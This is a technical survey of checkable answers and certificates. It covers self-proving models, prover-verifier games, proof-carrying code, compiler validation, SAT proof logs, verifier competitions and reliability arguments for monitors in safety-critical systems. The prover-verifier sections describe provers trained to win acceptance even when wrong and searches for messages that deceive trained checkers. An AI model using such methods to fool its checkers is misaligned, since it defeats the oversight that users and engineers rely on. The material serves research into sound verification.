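In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to prove to a checker that its answers are correct. The model receives an input, returns an answer, and then replies to the checker's questions over a fixed number of rounds. People write the checker by hand and prove it sound. Its soundness error is the highest probability with which any prover can get it to accept a wrong answer.

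A model's Verifiability is the probability that the checker accepts when the input is drawn from a given distribution μ and the model supplies both the answer and the replies to the checker. If this probability is at least β, the model is β-Self-Proving. It also answers correctly with probability at least β − s, because the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

| Guarantee | Property of | Holds for |
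|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the checker | every input, with an honest prover |
| Soundness | the checker | every input, every answer and every prover |
| Verifiability | the model | the average over μ |

A checker's soundness protects the user on each individual answer, whereas an accuracy score measures only how often the model is right. Verifiability, or how often the model produces proofs the checker accepts, is also an average. If the inputs change, the model may stop producing acceptable proofs, even though the checker remains just as sound. In a safety-critical system, this could happen in an emergency, when the inputs may be unusual.

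Amit and colleagues give two training methods. One, Transcript Learning, trains the model to reproduce complete dialogues that the verifier accepted. Training aims to raise the probability that the model's replies match the example. This probability is a lower bound on the Verifiability, because a dialogue that matches an accepted one is also accepted. The examples can come from running an honest prover. Sometimes it is easier to choose the proof first and then build a problem that it fits, but the model may then learn patterns specific to how the problems were built instead of a general method.

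The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no example dialogues. The model generates an answer and its replies to the checker, the training program runs the checker, and the model's parameters change only if the checker accepts. A model that never succeeds learns nothing this way, so Transcript Learning has to come first. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now widely used to train language models, as an implementation of their method.

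The number of examples needed for Transcript Learning provably grows at most with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends, which favours short proofs. The theorem assumes a concave training objective, which neural networks generally do not have.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters to compute greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. As proof of each answer, the model gave the pair of multipliers from the extended Euclidean algorithm. The checker is deterministic and never accepts a wrong answer. They tested the models on 1,000 pairs of numbers that were not in the training data.

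| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers was right most often, but a user can't tell which 0.2% of its answers were wrong. The model in the last row was wrong on 1.4% of the pairs, and the checker rejected all of those answers. The checker also rejected correct answers to another 2.6% of the pairs because the multipliers were wrong. With plain Transcript Learning, such false rejections affected 38.5% of the pairs.

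The intermediate steps in the last row are the first few lines of Euclid's algorithm, which the model writes down before the multipliers. The models proved more answers than the algorithm can finish within the number of steps shown in training, so they did more than copy these steps. Training runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each, while the reinforcement learning run took over a month. The reinforcement learning run started from a weaker model than the one in the table. The paper gives the weaker model's success rate as 40% in one place and 48% in another.

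Each task needs its own checker and, so far, its own trained model. Learning to write proofs can also make a model's answers slightly worse, as the table shows. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second model to rewrite each solution in a checkable form with the same answer.

### Checkers that are trained too

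Someone has to write the checker for a Self-Proving model, and they need a formal postcondition to do it. Hammond and Adam-Day consider a case without one, where the task is to decide whether a program does what a description in ordinary language asks. They train a neural network as the checker, alongside a stronger network as the prover.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced games in which training rewards the checker for correct verdicts and the prover whenever the verdict is "yes", even if that is wrong. In one task, the networks had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's position, and the checker learned to look there. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the position of the most similar patch, and the checker rejected it.

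Anil and colleagues prove that when the checker commits to a strategy first and the problem comes later, the equilibria of the game between prover and checker are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Other orders of play can fail. If the prover commits first, it does best to send messages that carry no information, because the checker would use any information against it. If the checker already knows the problem when it chooses its strategy, it can output the right answer without learning to check anything.

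This theorem assumes that such a protocol is among the available strategies, and training may not reach an equilibrium at all. Hammond and Adam-Day show that equilibria and sound protocols also no longer match in a single-message game of this kind when the players can choose from more strategies. They point out that ordinary training minimises the average error, so a checker can do well on unseen programs while a prover can still fool it with certain incorrect code. A safety-critical system needs a low worst-case error, but training can measure the worst case only over the examples it has.

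The soundness of a trained checker usually has to be tested empirically. Anil and colleagues did this by freezing the checker and searching directly for messages that would deceive it. Their checkers held up on two small tasks, whereas checkers trained with cooperative provers were easy to deceive. Like a passed test, a failed search is evidence of soundness but not proof, because a better search might find a deceptive message.

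Under strong assumptions, a trained checker can be proven sound, meaning that it accepts no faulty argument. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies how to train sound checkers of step-by-step reasoning from correct arguments alone, while rejecting only a small share of correct ones. If a known family of candidate checkers contains a perfect one, the learner can discard every candidate that rejects a training example, then accept only arguments that all the remaining candidates accept. The perfect checker is never discarded, so no faulty argument gets through. Nobody knows such a family for ordinary-language tasks.

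### When the checker makes mistakes

Often a person checks the model's answer, and sometimes they make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves guarantees for a person who questions a language model about one claim, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. The guarantees require limits, for each round, on how often the check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Given these limits, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model does.

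Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time, as in Freivalds' test, and the person makes a mistake in 10% of checks. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so its probability of passing ten rounds is below 1%. But a true claim must also pass all ten rounds, and the probability that the person makes no mistakes may be only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the person makes a mistake in 1% of checks, seven rounds are enough to bring the probability of accepting a false claim below 1%, and a true claim passes all seven with a probability of about 93%.

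Each check must also have a good chance of catching an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule against randomly chosen requirements. If the schedule violates one of 50 requirements, each random check has a 1/50 chance of finding the violation. Reducing the risk of missing it to below 1% takes 228 random checks, so the organiser would do better to check all 50 requirements. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because a single wrong entry affects the result for half of all the random columns.

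Breaking the work into small checks can help people check answers. Zhang and colleagues give an example, with assumed figures for mental effort, in which five random checks of a matrix product meet the error targets but multiplying the matrices by hand with the same total effort does not. They also simulated the checking with a second language model. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the human error rates that the guarantees depend on are still unmeasured.

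*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) presents protocols for checking a claim about a model's average performance, such as its accuracy, when the model's owner and an auditor may score the same answer differently. If the two disagree on 2% of answers, the protocols can only distinguish true claims from claims that are off by more than 4 percentage points, twice the rate of disagreement.

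A second prover can make up for a weak checker. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a checker that has to choose the better of two models when finding the right answer to even one question may take an expensive laboratory experiment. In the simplest version, two competing provers report what they claim are the right answers to a sample of questions. If their reports differ, the checker runs an experiment on one of the disputed questions and then relies on the prover who was right. One experiment is enough, provided that at least one prover is honest. If both provers report the same wrong answers, the checker finds no difference and runs no experiment.

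## Certificates for generated code and solver results

A witness for a greatest common divisor covers a single output, but a witness for a compiled program has to cover every run, because the program will run on many inputs. Researchers have designed such witnesses, as well as witnesses for the results of solvers and program verifiers.

### Proof-carrying code

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and can reach all of the computer's memory. Some applications run faster if they can place a small program of their own inside the kernel, but a faulty or hostile program could overwrite anything there. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, let the kernel accept such programs from strangers if each arrives with a proof that it is safe. The method, known as proof-carrying code, has four steps:

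1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition that the kernel guarantees when it starts the program, the rules that a proof may use, and a procedure that computes a formula from the program's instructions. If this formula, the verification condition, is true, the program is safe.
2. The producer computes the verification condition and proves it.
3. The producer sends the machine code together with the proof.
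4. The kernel computes the verification condition again from the code it received and checks that the proof proves it. If so, it runs the code without further checks.

In one example, the kernel keeps two memory words for each user, a tag at address t and a data word at t + 8. A user's program may read both words, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The main part of the precondition is

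readable(t) ∧ readable(t + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⟹ writable(t + 8)).

The program reads both words and adds 1 to the data word if the tag is not 0. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction:

- Writing the data word requires writable(t + 8).
- The instruction before it skips the write if the tag is 0, which weakens the requirement to tag ≠ 0 ⟹ writable(t + 8).
- The instructions that read the two words add readable(t) and readable(t + 8).

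The precondition must imply the verification condition for every address and all memory contents. Here the two formulas are nearly identical, so the proof is short. If the programmer had not tested the tag, the verification condition would require writable(t + 8) in all cases. The precondition does not guarantee that when the tag is 0, so no proof would exist.

The actual program reaches the tag by adding 8 to t and later subtracting 8, so its proof also needs (t + 8) − 8 = t. This holds for ordinary integers, but the processor calculates modulo 2⁶⁴, so the proof rule applies only if t is a valid 64-bit value, which the full precondition guarantees.

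An attacker gains nothing by altering the code or the proof in transit. A changed program usually has a different verification condition, which the old proof does not prove. If the proof is still valid, the changed program is also safe.

But the policy covers only safety, not correctness. If someone changed the program to add 2 to the data word instead of 1, the kernel would accept the new program with the old proof, because the verification condition depends on where the program writes, not on what it writes. In an insulin pump, a proof under such a policy would show that the dosing program stays within its own memory, but not that it computes the right dose. The method also allows a postcondition, which could describe the right result, but Necula and Lee left it empty in this example and in their main experiment.

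That experiment used packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network packets to pass to an application. A filter could read only the packet and a small working memory, and write only to that memory. It could jump only forwards, which guarantees that it stops.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
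| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The checker was about five pages of C and ran on a 175-MHz processor. Once checked, the filters ran about ten times faster than filters in the usual interpreted language, which tests every memory access at run time. For the last filter in the table, the time saved made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on the network that Necula and Lee measured.

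Producing the proofs was harder. Necula and Lee's theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, and sometimes the programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic. None of the filters contained a loop. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the start of the loop. Necula and Lee wrote the invariant by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine and shipped it with the code. The package was 1,610 bytes, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. Proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, though none of theirs did.

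### Checking each run of a compiler

Engineers who prove a property of source code also need to know that the compiled code does what the source code does, which a safety proof does not show. A compiler bug can break that property without warning, and random testing has exposed many such bugs. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking every run of the compiler instead of proving the compiler correct. Developers would have to redo such a proof after each change to the compiler, which discourages improvements.

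In translation validation, an analyser compares the source program with the compiled program. If it can show that they match, it writes a proof, which a much simpler proof checker confirms. Otherwise it produces a counterexample, a run on which the two programs behave differently.

Pnueli and colleagues studied a compiler that translates SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. Their example program reads a number, outputs it, and counts down to 1 before reading the next number. Given 3 and then 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The C code repeats these lines forever:

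```
h2 = (ZN <= 1);
if (h2) read(FB);
if (h2) N = FB; else N = ZN - 1;
write(N);
ZN = N;
```

FB is the input, N is the output, and ZN is the previous output, which starts at 1. Each pass through the C code must match one step of the SIGNAL program, and the proof is by induction. At the start, both programs have the same previous output. Suppose they agree before some later step. If the previous output is 1 or less, the SIGNAL program reads a new number and outputs it, and the C code does the same because h2 is true. If the previous output is more than 1, both programs subtract 1 from it and output the result. They therefore agree after the step.

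If the compiler had written `ZN < 1` in the first line, the proof would fail immediately. When the previous output is 1, the SIGNAL program reads a number, but the C code would skip the read and output 0.

The analyser can find such proofs automatically because it is designed for the way this compiler arranges its C code, including the point in the loop where the variables of the two programs should match. A different compiler needs a different analyser. *Translation Validation for Synchronous Languages*, by Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, describes a later automatic tool, CVT, for C code generated from the design languages StateMate and Sildex.

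Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman saw full automation as an advantage over proof-carrying code, which they said required people to produce the verification condition by hand. In the packet-filter experiment, however, Necula and Lee's assembler computed the condition, and people supplied only the loop invariants and an occasional arithmetic fact.

### CompCert, a compiler proved once

Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that covers every program it compiles. Leroy's team wrote the proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The proof shows that if a source program never performs an undefined operation and CompCert returns machine code for it, the machine code has the same observable behaviour as the source program, including the sequence of inputs and outputs and whether the program stops.

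The theorem lets the compiler return an error instead of code, so a compiler that always failed would satisfy it. It also guarantees nothing for a source program that reads past the end of an array, because C leaves the result undefined. In 2009, the development had taken about three person-years and consisted of 42,000 lines of Coq, with 14% for the compiler's algorithms and 76% for the correctness proof.

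For some steps, the team checks the result instead of proving the algorithm correct. One such step is register allocation, which assigns each variable a storage location. Suppose a program computes a = 2, b = 3 and c = a + b, and does not use a or b again. It needs a and b at the same time, so they must be in different registers, but c can reuse a's register. This is a graph-colouring problem in which variables are points, registers are colours, and a line joins any two variables that the program needs at the same time.

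Before version 2.0, the CompCert C compiler assigned variables to registers or stack slots by colouring a graph, in which lines joined variables that could not share a location. An unverified program chose the colours. A small checker, proved correct in Coq, then confirmed that no two joined variables had the same location and that each variable had the right kind of register. If the check failed, CompCert stopped without producing code. Version 2.0, released in 2013, introduced a new register allocator whose results are also checked.

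Leroy calls a checker of translations verified if someone has proved, for every source program S and compiled program C, that

Validate(S, C) = true ⟹ C preserves the behaviour of S.

An unverified compiler that releases only code accepted by such a checker gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. However, by Rice's theorem, a sound checker must reject some correct translations. When that happens, an engineer may have to rewrite the source code or turn off an optimisation. CompCert now compiles software for aircraft and generator control, which later sections cover.

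### Proof logs from SAT solvers

Many verification tools pass their hardest problems to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. An engineer can build the formula so that it has a solution exactly when some input breaks a safety property. An independent checker can confirm a solution by substituting its values into the formula, but if the solver reports that there is no solution, it has to supply a proof for the checker to verify.

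SAT solvers work with clauses, which are lists of conditions of which at least one must hold. Take these four clauses, where ¬a means that a is false:

1. a or b
2. a or ¬b
3. ¬a or b
4. ¬a or ¬b

Suppose a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So a must be true, and the solver records this as clause 5, which is just a. Clause 3 now forces b to be true, which makes clause 4 false. This second contradiction did not depend on any assumption, so the four clauses have no solution. The solver records this as the empty clause, which no values can satisfy.

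Forcing a value because a clause has only one possible condition left is called unit propagation. To check a derived clause, a checker assumes that the clause is false and propagates until it finds a contradiction. The solver's log lists the derived clauses in order and ends with the empty clause. Two common formats, DRAT and LRAT, record the example as follows, with 1 for a and 0 to end each list:

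| Derived clause | DRAT line | LRAT line |
|---|---|---|
| a | `1 0` | `5 1 0 1 2 0` |
| empty clause | `0` | `6 0 5 3 4 0` |

A DRAT line contains only the new clause, so the checker must search for the earlier clauses that lead to a contradiction. An LRAT line begins with the number of the new clause and ends with hints, which are the numbers of the clauses to use, in order. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains that an LRAT checker does not search, which makes it small enough to verify.

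Wrong hints cannot make a sound checker accept a false result. If the hints for clause 5 were 1 and 3, clause 1 would force b to be true as before, but clause 3 would then hold. The checker would find no contradiction and would reject the log. The program that adds the hints therefore does not need to be verified. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, extended the unverified checker DRAT-trim to write LRAT logs. A solver can produce a DRAT log, DRAT-trim can add the hints, and a verified checker can then accept or reject the resulting LRAT log.

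Both formats also let the solver add clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. For example, if the variable c occurs nowhere in the formula, the solver may add the clause c. The formula does not imply c, but any solution still works with c set to true. Reaching the empty clause after such steps still proves that the original formula has no solution. The solver can also delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory and cannot remove a solution.

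Logs can be far larger than the formulas they refute. Heule, Kullmann and Marek's 2016 computer proof of a theorem about Pythagorean triples produced a DRAT log of almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a verified checker for GRIT, a format similar to LRAT. The checker reads the log in pieces, because a simpler version loaded the whole log at the start and risked running out of memory.

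### Proof logs for integer programs

The multipliers that prove a linear program's answer optimal are often not enough when the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the task is to maximise y, where x and y are whole numbers, y ≤ 2x and y ≤ 2 − 2x. Adding the two limits gives 2y ≤ 2, so y is at most 1. But y can equal 1 only when x = ½, so no whole-number solution reaches this bound.

A solver proves that the true maximum of y is 0 by splitting the problem into two cases. If x ≤ 0, the first limit gives y ≤ 0. If x ≥ 1, the second gives y ≤ 2 − 2 = 0. Since x is a whole number, it must be either at most 0 or at least 1, so y can't exceed 0. The point x = 0, y = 0 reaches this value.

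VIPR, a format that Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy introduced in 2017, records such arguments line by line. Each line is an inequality with a reason that the checker can test:

- An assumption starts one side of a split, such as x ≤ 0.
- A linear combination adds multiples of earlier inequalities.
- Rounding tightens a limit on whole numbers, for example from x + y ≤ 3.5 to x + y ≤ 3.
- A final kind of line removes the assumptions when both sides of a split give the same inequality.

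The checker calculates in exact fractions, so it rejects inequalities that hold only approximately. The log must also contain a proof for every branch of the search. If the solver splits every case in two, 30 levels deep, there are 2³⁰ branches, or about a billion, although a good solver usually closes most of them early.

### Witnesses in the software-verification competition

Program verifiers try to prove properties of source code automatically, but they sometimes give wrong answers. A verifier receives a program and a property, such as that the program never calls a certain error function, and returns True or False. In SV-COMP, a yearly competition, verifiers are asked to support their answers with witnesses, which separate tools called validators then try to confirm. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that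 validators examined 229,118 witnesses from C verifiers in 2026.

A witness for the answer True, called a correctness witness, typically contains loop invariants. Consider this program:

```
x = 0;
while (x < 10) x = x + 2;
if (x != 10) error();
```

The invariant is that x is even and at most 10. A validator can confirm the program in three steps:

- The invariant holds at the start, because 0 is even and at most 10.
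- Each round preserves it. If x is even and below 10, it is at most 8, so x + 2 is even and at most 10.
- When the loop ends, x is at least 10, and by the invariant at most 10. So x = 10, and the program does not call `error()`.

The statement x ≤ 10 is also true in every round, but it fails the second step on its own because it allows x = 9, which would make the next value 11. The verifier has to find an invariant that is both true and strong enough, which is usually the hard part.

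The proof does not show that the loop ends. If the second line left x unchanged, the program would run forever and never reach the third line, so True would still be the right answer. SV-COMP treats termination as a separate property.

When the verifier answers False, it supplies a violation witness, which describes a run that breaks the property. If the second line added 3 instead of 2, x would take the values 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the program would call `error()`. The validator only has to follow this run. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) explains that the older witness format uses an automaton, while the newer one describes the run as a series of waypoints, each with a place in the source code and a condition.

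*SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), which defines a language for verification tasks, treats validation as the same task as verification, with the witness as an aid. This lets developers reuse a verifier as a validator. But such a validator may ignore a useless invariant and prove the program correct by itself, in which case the witness contributed nothing to the proof. In 2026, the organisers of SV-COMP, the software verification competition, cut the time limit for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that make the proof much easier.

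The three highest-ranked verifiers had these results on the 36,402 C tasks:

| Verifier | Solved | Right, but witness not confirmed | Wrongly answered False | Wrongly answered True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 |

Validators failed to confirm about 4% of the correct answers from the verifiers UAutomizer and CPAchecker, and 2% of those from Symbiotic. In the category that tests for calls to the error function, they failed to confirm a quarter of the correct answers from ESBMC-kind.

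The number of confirmed answers is lower than the number in the "solved" column. For memory safety and for many programs with arrays or floating-point numbers, no format for correctness witnesses was available, so a correct answer of True counted without a witness. For termination and multi-threaded programs, validation of correctness witnesses was optional in 2026, but SV-COMP will make it mandatory from 2027.

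Validators also make mistakes. UAutomizer's validator solved 74,061 of 105,754 correctness-witness tasks and wrongly confirmed 11 witnesses. CPAchecker's solved 73,398, with 2 wrong confirmations and 16 wrong refutations, and Goblint's solved 52,863 without a known error. For most witnesses, however, the organisers determine the right verdict by a vote, which counts if at least two validators reach a verdict and at least 75% of them agree. An error that most validators share would therefore pass as correct.

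A verifier can score if any one validator confirms its answer. UAutomizer and CPAchecker each compete as both a verifier and a validator, so a fault in code shared by a tool's two versions could cause the verifier to give a wrong answer and the validator to confirm it.

### What each acceptance leaves to trust

Besides the hardware and the software that runs the checker, each method leaves other things in the trusted base.

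| Accepted witness | What it proves | What must still be right |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | The program obeys the safety policy | The policy, its model of the processor, the kernel's promise to meet the precondition, and the proof checker |
| Translation validation | This compiled program matches its source | The source program, the models of both languages, and the proof checker |
| LRAT log | The formula has no solution | The translation of the safety question into a formula, and the log checker |
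| VIPR log | No whole-number solution is better | The stated limits and objective, and the log checker |
| SV-COMP correctness witness | The program has the stated property | The choice of property, the validator, and its interpretation of C |

A correct model of a processor can still omit important behavior. Necula and Lee's model leaves out timing and interrupts, so their proofs cannot show that a controller responds before a deadline.

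CompCert's theorem relies on formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, which Leroy considers the most delicate part of its trusted base. If the definition of C differs from what programmers expect, the compiled program can behave in ways they don't expect even if the proof is flawless. Leroy suggests expert reviews and tests of the definitions, which can give reasonable confidence but no proof. The trusted base also includes Coq, the tools that turn the Coq code into a running compiler, and the assembler and linker that process CompCert's output.

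*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes a risk in how CompCert calls outside algorithms, such as the one that chooses registers. A Coq function always returns the same result for the same input, but an outside program may not if it makes random choices or remembers earlier calls. A proof that relies on two calls with the same input giving the same result can therefore reach a false conclusion, even if the checker correctly accepted each result.

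## How far a partial checker lowers risk

Safety engineers state risk as a probability of failure, so they need to know how much a checker reduces that probability. For the most dangerous failures in aircraft, the usual target is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains this figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10⁷ hours in total. If each of ten systems can fail catastrophically in ten ways, each of those failures is allowed a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

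### Why testing cannot show such low rates

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

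Extrapolating from repairs does not help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyse, each repair cut the failure rate by about three-quarters. At that pace the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers hope to reach very low failure rates by combining components whose individual failure rates are high enough to measure. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority's output. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the system fails about once in 10⁸ hours. Each version's rate is easy to test, since at that speed its first failure takes about 12 days on average. But if the versions do not fail independently, the system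 could fail on the order of once in a hundred hours.

Testing cannot show that versions fail independently at these rates either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, and two versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, yet the system would fail hundreds of times more often than if the versions failed independently.

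### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programmers can work entirely separately and still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. For a given x, two versions both fail with probability θ(x)², because neither programmer influenced the other. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

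P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The second step rearranges the definition of variance. E[θ] is the probability that a single version fails, so E[θ]² is the probability that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the probability that both versions fail is higher than E[θ]².

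For example, suppose that no version fails on 99% of inputs, and that one version in ten fails on each of the remaining 1%, the hard inputs. A single version then fails on one input in a thousand. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. In fact both fail on one in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001), which is a hundred times as often. This is because any input that makes the first version fail must be a hard one, and the second version fails on one hard input in ten.

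Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they tried several assumed distributions. In one, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among 5 would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but with the assumed variation in difficulty, 17 are needed. Voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails on it 65% of the time, and adding versions raises that figure.

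The formula describes the average over all pairs of versions. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input, but you cannot tell this from their separate failure rates. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write in *Modelling software design diversity* that using several versions clearly brings some gain, but that there is no agreement on how much.

A generator and a checker do different jobs, so each has its own hard inputs. Littlewood and Miller extended the formula to programs developed in different ways, as van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, recounts:

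P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here θ_A(x) can stand for the probability that the generator is wrong on x, and θ_B(x) for the probability that the checker misses a wrong answer on x. Their covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss more errors on the inputs where the generator is more often wrong. If the checker is strongest on those inputs, the covariance is negative and the pair lets through fewer wrong answers than if they failed independently.

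Suppose the checker misses half of all wrong answers on the hard 1% of inputs in the earlier example, and none on the rest. An engineer who plants errors on randomly chosen inputs will find that it misses 0.5% of them. But the generator makes all its errors on hard inputs, so in use the checker misses 50%. Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, argue that the gain from pairing a program with a checker is as difficult to assess as the gain from several versions of the same program.

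### When multiplying is legitimate

Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which engineers may multiply probabilities. It arose from the shutdown system of the Sizewell B reactor, in which either of two channels can shut the reactor down. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The backup channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and it may have no design faults.

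Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so every system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
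2. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole and is the same for every demand. If A fails, the demand may be a hard one, but this does not make it any more likely that B contains a fault.
3. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore p_A × p_B, which is an upper limit on the system's failure probability.

The limit is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Eckhardt and Lee's problem does not arise, because only p_A depends on which demand occurs. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which can fail, but too rarely to matter in practice.

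In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and one doubt can affect both estimates. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ lowers their product to 10⁻⁸, but the limit stays just above 10⁻⁵ because C is unchanged. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no less than 10⁻⁵ for common faults. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) reviewed research, standards and aircraft designs and found no established way to measure a system's protection against shared software faults.

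The value of p_B is also a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple and thoroughly analysed channel, but they say that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A formal proof supports a low value but does not establish it, because the specification may be wrong.

### Failures outside the checked properties

For a partial checker, the product covers only failures that violate a property it tests. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once every 100,000 hours, and 90% of these failures violate the checked property. Even a perfect checker would miss the other 10%, leaving one dangerous failure every million hours. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the checker is imperfect adds less than 1% to that remaining risk. Testing another property could therefore reduce the risk far more than further work on proving the checker correct.

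In general, if f is the rate of dangerous failures and s is the share that violates a checked property, the remaining rate is at most

f × (1 − s + s × p_B).

Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the checked properties from the safety case, the argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from the software's detailed requirements. Their example is an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. A monitor that compared the amounts in the different tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

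### False alarms

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the A340's designers made the warning computer ignore the monitor to avoid false alarms. A missed failure requires both the main channel and the monitor to go wrong, but the monitor can cause a false alarm on its own. Their formula for the risk per hour counts both:

Risk ≤ c₁(M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂(M₂ + R × P₂).

The first part covers missed failures, where c₁ is the cost of one, F is the main channel's failure rate, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss failures. The second part covers false alarms, where c₂ is the cost of one, P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes them, and R is the rate of false alarms if it has such a fault. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of missed failures and false alarms, respectively, due to shared parts such as sensors.

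Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a P₁ of 10⁻³ already reduces the risk of missed failures considerably. If false alarms have serious consequences, P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless tests of the monitor show that R is small. Dangerous failures are rare, so most alarms can be false even with a fairly good monitor. If the controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, pilots or operators get a hundred false alarms for every real failure.

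A monitor can also raise a harmful alarm while working as specified. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments.

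### How many accepted outputs are wrong

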